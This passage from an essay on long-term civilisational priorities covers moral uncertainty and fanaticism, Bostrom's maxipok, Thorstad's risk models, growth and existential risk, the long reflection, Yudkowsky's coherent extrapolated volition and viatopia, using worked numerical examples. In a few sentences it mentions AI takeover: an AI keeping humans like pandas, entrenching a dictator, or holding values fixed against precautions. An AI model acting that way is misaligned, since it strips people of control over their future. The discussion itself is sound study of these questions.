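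MacAskill and colleagues reply that uncertainty about facts creates the same problem. If a mugger promises astronomical benefits in return for a wallet, anyone who maximises expected value seems to have to hand it over. MacAskill and colleagues expect that whatever solves the problem for uncertainty about facts will also solve it for uncertainty about aims. Baker tests several solutions and doubts that any of them carries over easily.

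One option is to put the scores through a function that flattens out, such as 100 × tanh(*x*/100), which never exceeds 100. A score of 10 becomes 9.97, so ordinary scores barely change, but the sect's 10 million becomes 100 and adds only 0.0001 to the total. But the function also nearly erases real differences between large scores. Suppose 100,000 points are at stake on a view with 49% credence and 10,000 on a view with 51%. Both become roughly 100, so the second view wins despite its much smaller stakes.

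Another solution is to leave out anything one knows to be false. This might deal with the mugger, but one can doubt a moral view without knowing that it is false. Serious philosophers have held, for example, that some acts are absolutely forbidden, or that the welfare of countless future people should govern much of what we do now.

Variance normalisation and bargaining both limit the sect's influence, because neither is sensitive to the absolute size of its claims. For the same reason, normalisation gives Dudeism as much influence as Singer's view. Baker concludes that it is hard for a rule like expected choiceworthiness to reflect genuine stakes without letting fanatical views decide the outcome. The rule's defenders could accept fanaticism, but he points out that they would then have to prioritise studying religions and mystical doctrines that promise ever larger infinities. Attention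 to small risks is not itself fanatical, since people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. The sect's case seems wrong because the stakes come entirely from its doctrine, and any other sect could outweigh it by claiming larger ones.

### Justifying the rule

The drafter may also be unsure which of these rules to follow. If she weighs them against one another, she needs a further rule for doing so, and the regress that began with her choice of aim resumes.

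Weighing the rules by their stakes would also favour the fanatical one. Baker considers someone who is unsure whether to maximise expected choiceworthiness or the flattened version of it, and who gives a tiny credence to a view with infinite stakes. The option favoured on that view is infinitely important under the first rule but has only a negligible advantage under the second. Someone who compares the stakes under each rule will therefore side with the first, which is the result the flattening was meant to prevent.

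Baker suggests that a defender could stop the regress by holding that people ought to follow the true theory of rational choice, whether or not they know which it is. Some philosophers similarly hold that we should do what is actually morally right, however unsure we are. But if the drafter may rely on the true theory of rational choice without being able to identify it, she needs a reason not to rely directly on the true aim in the same way. Being told to follow the true theory or the true aim doesn't help someone who doesn't know which theory or aim is true.

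Perhaps no rule is satisfactory. Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues that expected choiceworthiness is undefined on very minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, and that every other rule for moral uncertainty has pathologies too. If this is right, a drafter should use the rules to check her judgement, not to replace it. Most of them rank Secure first on the original scores, so she can recommend it without settling which rule is correct. The rules give different results once the assistant multiplies the knowledge scores by ten, and at that point she would do better to ask whether knowledge really matters that much.

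### How a bad weighing shows

A reviewer can check whether a draft's result depends on its units by scaling up each column in turn and seeing when the winner changes. In the drafter's table, Expand overtakes Secure if knowledge counts for more than 4 times as much as she assumed, or power for more than 2.2 times. Conserve overtakes Secure if preservation counts for more than 2.75 times as much. The drafter doesn't need an exact exchange rate, only some reason to think that the true figures fall below these limits. Without one, the winning aim may depend on her choice of units.

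A weighing can also count the same benefit twice. Ships and factories help a civilisation survive, and the survival scores should already include that help. If power is only a means, a separate column for it counts these benefits again. Without that column, her confidence becomes 50% in survival and 25% each in knowledge and preservation, and the totals are 4.5 for Expand, 7.25 for Secure and 6.5 for Conserve. Secure still wins, but Conserve moves well ahead of Expand, which had been second only because of power.

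No calculation will reveal that a view is missing. The drafter's table has no column for welfare, for example. Suppose that Secure would require several generations to live under strict rationing and surveillance, and that, judged only by how well people's lives go, Expand would score 2, Secure 3 and Conserve 9. If she gives this view 20% and reduces the others in proportion, Conserve wins by 6.12 to 6.04. The easiest way to find such a gap is to show the table to the people who would have to live under the winning programme and ask them what is missing.

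## How much to give up for survival

The drafter scored survival as one aim among several, but a civilisation must also survive to pursue the others. So even people who don't value survival for its own sake must decide how much knowledge, comfort or freedom to give up for a better chance of it.

### Bostrom's rule

Nick Bostrom puts survival, in a broad sense, ahead of almost everything else. He suggests that people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one in which humanity avoids existential catastrophe. He calls this rule "maxipok". He defines an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development.

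The argument for giving up a lot to survive depends on how much extinction would destroy. Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because survivors of the first could rebuild over some centuries, while extinction might cut off billions of years of history. Suppose this future is worth a million times as much as the present century. Raising the chance of getting it by one in 100,000 is then worth as much as ten centuries like ours, and little else people could do would be worth as much.

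MacAskill and Assadi (2026) point out in *Beyond Existential Risk* that extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. A world government might become permanently totalitarian, or an artificial intelligence might take over and keep humans alive much as we keep giant pandas. Humanity would survive in both cases but lose its potential. Our species might also die out after creating successors who fulfil that potential. Because Bostrom's definition counts the loss of potential as a catastrophe, he doesn't have to approve of a prison that lasts ten million years. But a drafter who adopts his rule must decide what humanity's potential is, so she still has to choose other aims.

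The rule also ignores differences between the outcomes that count as OK. MacAskill and Assadi imagine that terrorists could soon use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of this from 1% to 0%, but it would also make civilisation more authoritarian and less diverse, lowering the value of the future by 5% for good. If the future is worth 100 without such a government, its expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it. Maxipok still recommends the government. To show what has gone wrong, MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action into two parts:

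change in expected value = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

*P* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. A 1 marks the figures if we act, and a 0 marks the figures if we don't. For the world government, the change in expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (−5), or −4. Under maxipok, only the first term counts, which is the gain of 1 from greater safety.

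This would do little harm if every likely future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, and nobody could change that. Some people expect futures to split this way because they think any decent civilisation will eventually converge on the best values, though that is far from certain. Others think the best use of resources is so much better than the rest that only a civilisation devoted to it would achieve much. MacAskill and Assadi answer that different groups may divide the resources between them. If the groups that use them best control a quarter of the settled planets, the future might have about a quarter of its possible value, and a treaty could raise that to a third.

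MacAskill and Assadi think this century is at least as likely to fix some values or institutions indefinitely as it is to bring extinction. For example, a dictator might seize power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then acquire an artificial intelligence able to enforce his rule forever. This possibility weakens the argument that, because even dictatorships and world wars eventually fade, only extinction has permanent effects.

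Bostrom called maxipok at best a rule of thumb. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that we should therefore judge it by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other simple rules. This is fair, and the rule may work well for someone deciding which research to fund. However, it leads to bad decisions about permanent institutions that make people safer but worse off, and these are among the decisions for which a civilisation most needs an aim.

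### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, counts both kinds of improvement by multiplying two numbers:

expected value of the future = chance of survival × value if we survive

"Survival" here means getting through this century without losing nearly everything of value. MacAskill gives an example, with figures close to his own views, in which the chance of survival is 80% and the future, if we survive, is worth 10% as much as the best feasible one. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Ending all risk this century would raise it to 10%, while making the future as good as possible would raise it to 80%. Raising the value of the future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk altogether, since 80% of 12.5% is also 10%.

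The comparison depends heavily on the 10%, as one can see by keeping the chance of survival at 80% and changing the other figure.

| Value if we survive | Gain from ending all risk this century | Gain from perfecting the future |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 72 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 40 points |
| 80% | 16 points | 16 points |
| 90% | 18 points | 8 points |

Whichever is further below 100%, the chance of survival or the value of the future as a share of the best possible, has more room for improvement. With a 99% chance of survival and a future worth 1% of the best, perfecting the future would matter 9,801 times as much as ending the risk.

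Nobody can observe the 10% figure. MacAskill thinks a future could be wonderful compared with today and still fall far short of what is possible. Someone who thinks peace, health and freedom for everyone would be nearly as good as any future could be might put the figure at 90%, and would then give priority to survival. The two could make the same predictions and disagree only about value.

Since no one can simply bring about a perfect future, it is fairer to compare how much the same effort could raise the chance of survival or the value of the future if civilisation survives. On MacAskill's figures, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.1 points to the expected value, and so does raising the value of the future from 10% to 10.125%. But improvements in value are harder to verify, because engineers can test whether a shelter keeps out a pathogen, while there is no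 similar test of whether a constitution has made the next million years 1% better. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his position, and claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

Two other considerations favour work on the quality of the future. Most people already want to avoid catastrophe for their own sake and their families', so the future's quality probably gets less attention. MacAskill also takes from the economist Philip Trammell the point that a world that needs saving is more likely to be badly organised. If so, the future saved by preventing a catastrophe is worth less than an average future. This seems right for a war that the world's leaders nearly started, but much less so for an asteroid.

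### When the danger never ends

MacAskill's chance of survival covers only this century. If humanity is likely to destroy itself in the next century or the one after, the future that we save now will be short. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses a simple model, originally Toby Ord's, to work out how much difference this makes. Every century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

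*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

This comes to only four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 if it is 0.1%.

Suppose every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk, *r*, of ending civilisation, and we can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* without affecting later risks. If we survive this century, we get its value, *v*, plus a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, for a total of *v*/*r*. Our action raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so it gains *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*, which doesn't depend on *r*. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%, because a higher risk gives us more to remove but leaves a shorter future to save. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only the value of one century.

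In Thorstad's model, a high risk of extinction makes reducing that risk less valuable, although people often argue that it makes the reduction astronomically valuable. Thorstad finds that more generous assumptions raise the value less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its distance from now, cutting this century's risk of 20% by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century. If every century has the same value, cutting the risk by a tenth in this century and every future one is worth five-ninths of a century.

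The result changes if the danger is temporary. The table below gives Thorstad's figures for cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, assuming the risk falls to 0.1% per century after the dangerous period.

| Length of the dangerous period | Value of the cut, in centuries |
|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 16 |
| 5 centuries | 8.3 |
| 10 centuries | 2.8 |
| 20 centuries | 0.4 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 |

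People who survive this century have a good chance of reaching a long and safe future if the danger lasts only two centuries, but they will almost certainly die out before it ends if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. She should do a great deal to survive if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts a year, she has practically no chance whatever she does and might as well enjoy the time she has.

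The case for large sacrifices therefore depends on having reason to expect the danger to end fairly soon. The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would acquire the wisdom to handle its technology, and Ord hopes for virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds these hopes too vague to justify expecting a large enough fall in risk. On unity, he points out that at least two countries each contain over 15% of the world's population. If either united with the rest of the world, its government would be responsible for less than seven times as many people, so safety should become less than seven times as important to it. He adds that if today's technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology might make the future more dangerous.

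### Gambling for power

A civilisation can also risk its survival to gain power. Suppose it can repeatedly take a gamble with a 99% chance of doubling its resources and a 1% chance of destroying it. Each round multiplies its expected resources by 1.98 (0.99 × 2), so a civilisation maximising expected resources will accept every time.

| Rounds | Chance that it still exists | Expected resources, starting from 1 |
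|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.98 |
| 10 | 90% | about 930 |
| 100 | 37% | about 5 × 10²⁹ |
| 500 | 0.7% | about 2 × 10¹⁴⁸ |

If a thousand civilisations played 500 rounds each, about seven would survive, with resources so enormous that the average across all thousand would still be very high. A ruler who accepts every round is correctly maximising average resources, but that is a strange aim. Resources are only useful for what people do with them, and doubling them rarely lets people do something twice as good.

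Suppose a people live for choral music, and with resources *R* they can achieve a fraction *R*/(*R* + 1) of the best musical life possible. One unit gives them half of it, and two units give them two thirds. Starting with one unit, they should accept the gamble six times, which brings them to 64 units and 98.5% of the best if they survive. A seventh round would raise this to 99.2%, but after allowing for the 1% chance of ruin they could expect only 98.2%. They should therefore stop after six rounds, which they have a 94% chance of surviving.

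Another civilisation might gain the same amount from every doubling, without limit. If its life is worth 1 at the start, each doubling adds 1, and each round carries a 1% risk of losing everything, it should stop after about 98 rounds. Another doubling would then add about 1%, which the risk cancels out. Its chance of surviving all those rounds is only 37%.

A drafter who finds this reckless could instead set a limit on the total risk from all such gambles. A limit of 5% would allow five rounds, which carry a total risk of about 4.9%. Such a limit forces a government to consider the whole series, which is useful because no single round looks especially dangerous. But any limit is somewhat arbitrary, and refusing a gamble isn't always safe, since a new technology may protect people from dangers they already face.

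### Whether value has a ceiling

The choral people stop early because their life can only get so good. Many people seem to think of the future this way. MacAskill and Assadi describe a society with a hundred billion wonderfully happy and free people at any given time, hardly any suffering, and a thriving natural world. Almost nobody would exchange it for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better, however much better. If value has a ceiling, and most futures in which we survive come close to it, then survival deserves priority for the same reason as in the bottom row of MacAskill's comparison.

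MacAskill and Assadi doubt that there is such a ceiling. If it applies to the total value of the universe, what we ought to do depends on how good life was in ancient societies or is on distant planets, which seems absurd. In a large enough universe, our contribution would also be tiny, and the curve of value approaching the ceiling would be almost straight over the small range we could affect. Someone who believed in the ceiling would then make nearly the same choices as someone who didn't, although she would care more about losses than gains. The choral people avoid this only because their ceiling applies to their own lives, not to the universe.

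Badness may have no limit even if goodness does, because a hell ten times as large seems much worse, while a utopia ten times as large may not be much better. There are about 10²² star systems within reach. If a utopia around one star is close to the ceiling on goodness, filling all the others with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as utopia is good. Anyone who gives this more than one chance in 10²² would have to conclude that humanity's survival is bad in expectation. Few people will accept that, so a drafter who relies on a ceiling needs a way to avoid this conclusion.

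### Faster growth and total risk

A civilisation that refuses every new gamble still faces the dangers it already has. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask whether developing technology more slowly would be safer. They start from the hazard rate, the probability of a man-made existential catastrophe per unit of time. The cumulative risk, *X*, is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and the chance of never having such a catastrophe is e^(−*X*). That chance is above zero only if *X* is finite, so a civilisation can avoid catastrophe forever only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero.

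If technology stopped advancing at a level with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. Returning to an earlier level of technology would not help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the following century again. If the world were set back often enough, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

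Faster growth can reduce the total risk because people spend less time at each dangerous stage. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. If the stage lasts a century, the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. Doubling the speed of growth shortens the stage to fifty years and reduces the chance to about 4.9%. Faster growth may raise the hazard rate for a while by bringing a worse stage closer, but humanity would have to go through that stage anyway. If the hazard rate never falls far enough, catastrophe is eventually certain however fast growth is.

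This assumes that everything affecting the hazard rate speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the danger grows with technology while safeguards improve on a fixed timetable. If technology grows slowly enough, the safeguards outpace it and humanity may survive, but if it grows too fast, catastrophe becomes certain. Some real cases seem to fit this description, since a laboratory can double its output of new pathogens much faster than countries can negotiate a treaty.

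Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that the hazard rate may eventually fall because safety is a luxury. As people become richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a sensible planner gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate rises at first and later falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that some economists propose for pollution. In their main model, the result depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of more consumption declines. If γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good life can be at any moment, and humanity has some chance of lasting. Without that ceiling, which disappears when γ is 1 or less, even the planner's best policy eventually ends in catastrophe. A planner with γ below 1 always thinks more consumption is worth a little more danger, like the ruler who keeps doubling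 her resources.

In their illustration, γ is 1.5, the hazard rate is now about 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the inputs to make the graph easier to read, so the figures are not a forecast.

Thorstad had criticised an earlier model by Aschenbrenner for linking the danger to consumption, when the people most worried about extinction blame technology. The newer model links the danger to technology, but Thorstad's objection that governments may not choose the best policy still applies. Each country would rather leave safety to the others, and politicians who face an election soon have little reason to spend money on the distant future. He adds that safety research can be dangerous too, since a machine that deflects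 asteroids from the Earth could also send one towards it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes another way for the curve to fail. If a powerful artificial intelligence is in charge and its values become fixed before anyone recognises the risk, it may never take the necessary precautions.

The danger may also come from introducing new technologies rather than having them. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, faster growth brings the risks forward without changing their total, and stopping growth would avoid the later ones. If introducing two technologies at once is more than twice as dangerous as introducing one, faster growth makes catastrophe more likely. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. A civilisation growing more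 slowly than this could become both richer and safer by speeding up. Above that rate, it has to choose between getting richer faster and being safer, and nobody knows what the rate is.

### Working out a price

A drafter who has to decide whether a particular sacrifice is worth making can go through four steps:

1. State how good the future would be if the civilisation survives, and which goods that includes, such as knowledge or the preservation of old cities.
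2. State how the risk will change over time, and what would bring the danger to an end.
3. State how much better life would be with twice the resources, and how much total risk is acceptable to get them.
4. Change each of these assumptions in turn and see whether the decision changes.

Suppose her government proposes a programme of rationing and inspections that would cut this century's risk of extinction from 20% to 18%. If the programme made this century and every later one worse by the same percentage, she should accept a loss of up to about 2.4%, because an 82% chance of 97.6 is worth as much as an 80% chance of 100. The risk in later centuries doesn't change this limit, because it affects both options equally.

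If only the present century makes the sacrifice, how much is worth giving up depends heavily on the risk in later centuries. On Thorstad's figures, the programme is worth a tenth of a century if a 20% risk continues forever, but 16 centuries if the risk ends after two centuries. In the second case, the calculation would justify giving up almost everything this century has. Most people would refuse, because they think they also owe something to people alive now.

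Her answer may also depend on what the resources are for. Suppose rejecting the programme would double her civilisation's resources. A people who want to map as many stars as possible should reject it, since an 80% chance of mapping twice as many stars is better than an 82% chance of mapping the present number. The choral people, who already have 64 units, should accept it, because an 82% chance of 98.5% of the best musical life is better than an 80% chance of 99.2%.

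She should also consider that the inspectors might refuse to give up their powers. If there is a 5% chance of this, and it would halve the value of this century and every later one, the expected loss is 2.5% of that value, which is just enough to make the programme not worth adopting.

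## Putting off the choice of a final aim

A drafter who cannot say how good the possible futures would be may doubt that anyone should choose a final aim yet. She could propose that her civilisation stay safe, keep its options open, and decide when it knows more. The best-known proposals of this kind differ over who finally decides, what people must leave alone in the meantime, and when the waiting ends.

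### What waiting is worth

Option value is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until she knows more. People can often recognise a good position to choose from before they know what to choose. In his Forethought essay on viatopia, MacAskill gives the examples of a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do in life but can still see that a good education will help, and of lost travellers who can climb to higher ground before they pick a direction.

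Suppose two aims are equally likely to be right. The future is worth 100 if the civilisation pursues the right one and nothing if it pursues the wrong one, so committing now is worth 50. If it waits and studies the question, it will find the right aim with a probability of 0.8, but there is a 10% risk that a catastrophe ends it first. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72

If the risk is *r* instead of 10%, waiting is worth (1 − *r*) × 80, which is more than 50 as long as *r* is below 37.5%. Here *r* includes only the risk added by waiting, because an asteroid can also hit a civilisation that has already chosen.

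Even if waiting adds a danger of only 0.1% a year, the total passes the 37.5% limit after about 470 years. A 10,000-year wait is worthwhile only if the added danger stays below about one in 21,000 a year. This is why people who propose very long waits want to make the world safe first.

The case for waiting depends on the assumption that study helps. If the civilisation is no better at choosing after centuries of debate, it still picks the right aim half the time, and waiting is worth 45. With a 10% risk, study has to raise the chance of a right answer above about 56% to be worth doing. Study could also lower that chance. If whoever runs the debate talks people into the wrong aim so often that they choose correctly only 40% of the time, waiting is worth 36.

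The case for waiting is also stronger when the wrong aim is assumed to be worth nothing. If pursuing the wrong aim would still give people decent lives worth 60, committing now is worth 80 and waiting 82.8, and a risk of just over 13% would make waiting a mistake. Someone who thinks most reasonable aims would turn out fairly well therefore has much less reason to wait than someone who thinks, like MacAskill, that a pleasant future could still fall far short of the best.

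### The long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord describes a plan for putting off this choice. Humanity would first reach "existential security", where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It would then take its time to work out what it wants, which Ord calls the long reflection, and only afterwards try to achieve its potential. The economist Robin Hanson quotes these passages at length and argues against them in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021).

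People disagree about how long this would take. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists suggestions from centuries to perhaps a million years. MacAskill once imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which he thought a trivial length of time for a species that might last billions of years. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) quotes the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, which gives spreading to the stars as an example of a decision that might be worth such a wait.

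Ord thinks humanity should be sufficiently confident in the broad shape of its aims before each bold step that it might be unable to reverse, such as redesigning human biology. He does not require unanimity or a finished moral theory. This standard would not apply to ordinary decisions, such as whether a city should build a tram line.

### Acting on what people would want

By 2004 Yudkowsky no longer thought that a greater intelligence would discover what is right and do it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that an artificial mind should instead work out what humanity would want under better conditions.

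Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. If you hand him box A, you respect his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, since Fred would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky's machine would extend this reasoning to everything people care about, working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

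The machine would act where these improved wishes agree. It would consider how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people share it, so a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we couldn't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

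When the machine can't predict what people would want, it should leave options open, and if human wishes turn out too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Yudkowsky regarded the scheme as a starting point. The machine's first job would be to work out what people would want in its place, which might be another machine, a constitution or nothing. He had second thoughts about some of the rules before he finished the essay, because a rule that requires compromise is very hard to remove if removing it also requires compromise.

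Predicting how a debate about the final aim would go, rather than holding it, shortens the wait. This avoids having to keep the world stable for 10,000 years, but it requires people to trust the prediction.

### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as only one possible form of viatopia. In the footnotes to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter version of his essay, he defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. On his illustrative figures in *Better Futures*, the present world's expected value is only 8% of that outcome's. In the waiting example, even a civilisation that commits at once just qualifies, because it is choosing between only two aims, one of which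 is right.

MacAskill compares this approach with two older ones. Utopians decide what a perfect society looks like and head for it. He thinks they have a bad record, since many utopias from Plato's *Republic* onwards now look horrible, and he expects our descendants to say the same of ours. The other approach, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism", is to fix the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill sees a lot in its favour but doubts that it is enough when many huge problems arrive together and somebody has to decide which come first. He expects this to happen during the development of AI far more capable than people.

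Besides the societal primary goods, MacAskill wants a viatopia to keep a wide variety of futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time. He also wants its structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. This conflicts somewhat with keeping futures open, because it closes off those in which people have replaced the structures. He calls the list provisional and promises later essays about what a viatopia would be like in practice. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists a separate series, published later in January 2026, on international projects to build advanced AI, including an essay with Rose Hadshar on world government.

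| | Who decides | What people leave alone meanwhile | When the waiting ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | Humanity, through debate that may last many generations | Steps that nobody could reverse, such as settling the stars | When people are confident enough in the broad shape of what they want |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Living people's improved wishes, as a machine predicts them | Whatever those wishes would agree in protecting | When the prediction gives a clear enough answer |
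| Viatopia | Whatever process of deliberation the society adopts | Anything that would close off most good futures | No fixed point, and possibly quite soon |

### Holding the world still

Hanson's main objection is that irreversible change happens all the time. Small choices made in different places tend to push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to a change nobody could undo without enormous expense. Whole countries came to depend on cars without any parliament voting for it, and reversing that now would mean rebuilding most of their towns. Hanson argues that preventing all such change for centuries would take far more control than preventing nuclear war or stopping asteroids, and that anything with that much control could fairly be called a "world government".

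Hanson also thinks people would get used to a static world of debate and come to see it as ideal. If ending the debate required a strong consensus, a small group could block every attempt, and the pause might last forever. To add this danger to the waiting example, suppose a permanent pause is worth 20, and a civilisation that avoids catastrophe gets stuck in one with probability *s*. Waiting is then worth 72 − 54*s*, which falls below 50 once *s* is above about 41%. A drafter who accepts the other figures can therefore think a permanent pause fairly likely and still choose to wait.

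Ord would answer that he wants only the bare minimum of binding international rules, and that a single world state might bring totalitarianism or fix bad values permanently. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter proposes banning only changes that are irreversible in principle, not those that are merely very hard to reverse. The reply is that reversibility depends on how much people are willing to sacrifice, and that with enough sacrifice perhaps nothing except total extinction is irreversible. So anyone drafting a ban on "irreversible" steps has to say how much sacrifice would be too much, and for whom.

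Another commenter gives an example that is a problem for any long pause. Suppose medicine could stop people from ageing. Ending death from old age might be a permanent and dangerous change, so a cautious civilisation would want to think about it first. But it is hard to imagine people funding Alzheimer's research while accepting a ban on living past 120 until philosophers have settled the question, since those who die in the meantime would gain nothing from a good decision made a thousand years later.

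Defenders of the long reflection reply in the same discussion that the alternatives may be worse. They also argue that change was slow for most of human history, so people may tolerate a static society better than Hanson expects. One defender suggests a more modest version, in which governments agree to hold back the most powerful AI for some decades and extend the agreement until they reach a consensus. This version is easier to imagine because most research could continue and each government would have to restrain only a few companies.

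### Getting there and staying there

Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), raises the problem that a civilisation may have to make some of its largest choices in order to become safe enough to think about them. To end the risk of nuclear war, the world might need a global government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but whether to create either is the kind of question the reflection is supposed to settle. MacAskill has suggested that people might enhance their intelligence before the reflection so that they reason better, but whether people should redesign themselves is another question for the reflection.

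Even after a civilisation becomes safe, its people will be tempted to stop waiting. If the first group to settle the galaxy would gain a great deal, each group has a reason to leave before the others do, and a stronger reason if it expects the others to leave soon. If ten states could each break the pause, and each had a 1% chance of doing so in any century, the pause would have a 90% chance of lasting one century but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a hundred centuries. Stocker concludes that holding everybody to the pause would require authoritarian institutions.

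He considers having computers do the reflecting as a way out. By one estimate, all the humans who have ever lived performed about 10³⁶ mental operations in total, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second. If moral philosophy only needs more thinking, such a machine could finish it before anyone had time to cheat. But somebody has to build the machine first, and people may make irreversible mistakes in the meantime.

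Stocker also doubts that philosophy mostly needs more thinking. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery, which his society depended on. The philosophers of a long reflection would also depend on their society, and if it had become safe by creating and destroying vast numbers of conscious machines, they might be slow to see anything wrong with that. One can reply that slave societies eventually produced abolitionists. But those societies also had to contend with enslaved people who resisted and with countries that had done without slavery. A world organised around a single debate might contain fewer people able to challenge its practices.

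### Whose reflection, and from what starting point

Suppose the civilisation solves these practical problems and everyone thinks hard in perfect safety. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) asks whether this would lead to one answer or many. He examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value. The view is easy to accept when the person is mistaken about the facts. If Alfred loves taking his puppy to the park, but the puppy is really an unconscious robot, a better-informed Alfred would stop caring about its happiness.

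But Carlsmith thinks most interesting cases are different. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would convert her too, and wonders whether her idealised self should read it. She will approve of either choice afterwards, saying that the book opened her eyes if she read it, or that she avoided a kind of brainwashing if she didn't. On the view Carlsmith is examining, no independent truth about value can decide between these verdicts, because her idealised attitudes are supposed to determine what is valuable for her.

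He also points out how strange a fully informed person would be. Since a human brain could not hold all the relevant information, he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. "Galaxy Joe" proposes to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, but cannot explain to the ordinary Joe why this would be good. The ordinary Joe would rather have happy puppies playing in the grass, and he has no obvious way to tell whether Galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has just become an alien.

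The drafter may not find the right method of reflection by asking her people which one they prefer, because they may disagree, and some will prefer a method that locks in their present mistakes. Asking which method they would choose if they were wiser requires a method for making them wiser. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that cannot agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system. It doesn't help much if people endorse a method after using it, because someone who has been brainwashed may also regard the experience as enlightenment.

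Yudkowsky saw part of this difficulty. He accepted that different reasonable definitions of what people would want might lead to different stable answers, and suggested that the machine could check whether one obviously stood out. But the machine would need a standard for what counts as standing out, and choosing that standard raises the same question.

The 0.8 in the waiting example depends on there being a right aim that reflection can find. If an aim is instead right because reflection leads to it, reflection cannot fail. But the same would be true of someone else's reflection that started from different books and led to the opposite aim. The drafter would then have to say which reflection she trusts, and she could not settle that by studying the facts further.

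She can still defend modest improvements. Nearly everyone would want Fred to get the diamond, and most people would rather decide about war when they are calm and well informed than in a panic. If people can understand and approve each small step beforehand, they need not trust a being they can't follow. This supports waiting a few decades to correct known errors much better than it supports obeying a galactic brain. Carlsmith similarly thinks people can choose to give their hypothetical selves some authority, but cannot leave it to those selves to decide what to value.

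The choice of who takes part also involves values. Yudkowsky gives a say to every living person, but animals count only as far as people care about them. He wants the machine to consider how people would influence each other, but allows it to ignore some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. Few people will object to that, but it relies on someone's judgement about which influences make people better. *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests another reason why it matters who takes part. People often correct their values because someone else challenges them, so a few hundred clever people in one building would be unlikely to arrive at the ultimate theory of ethics.

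### Whether people would come to agree

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think it is unlikely that, even under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about.

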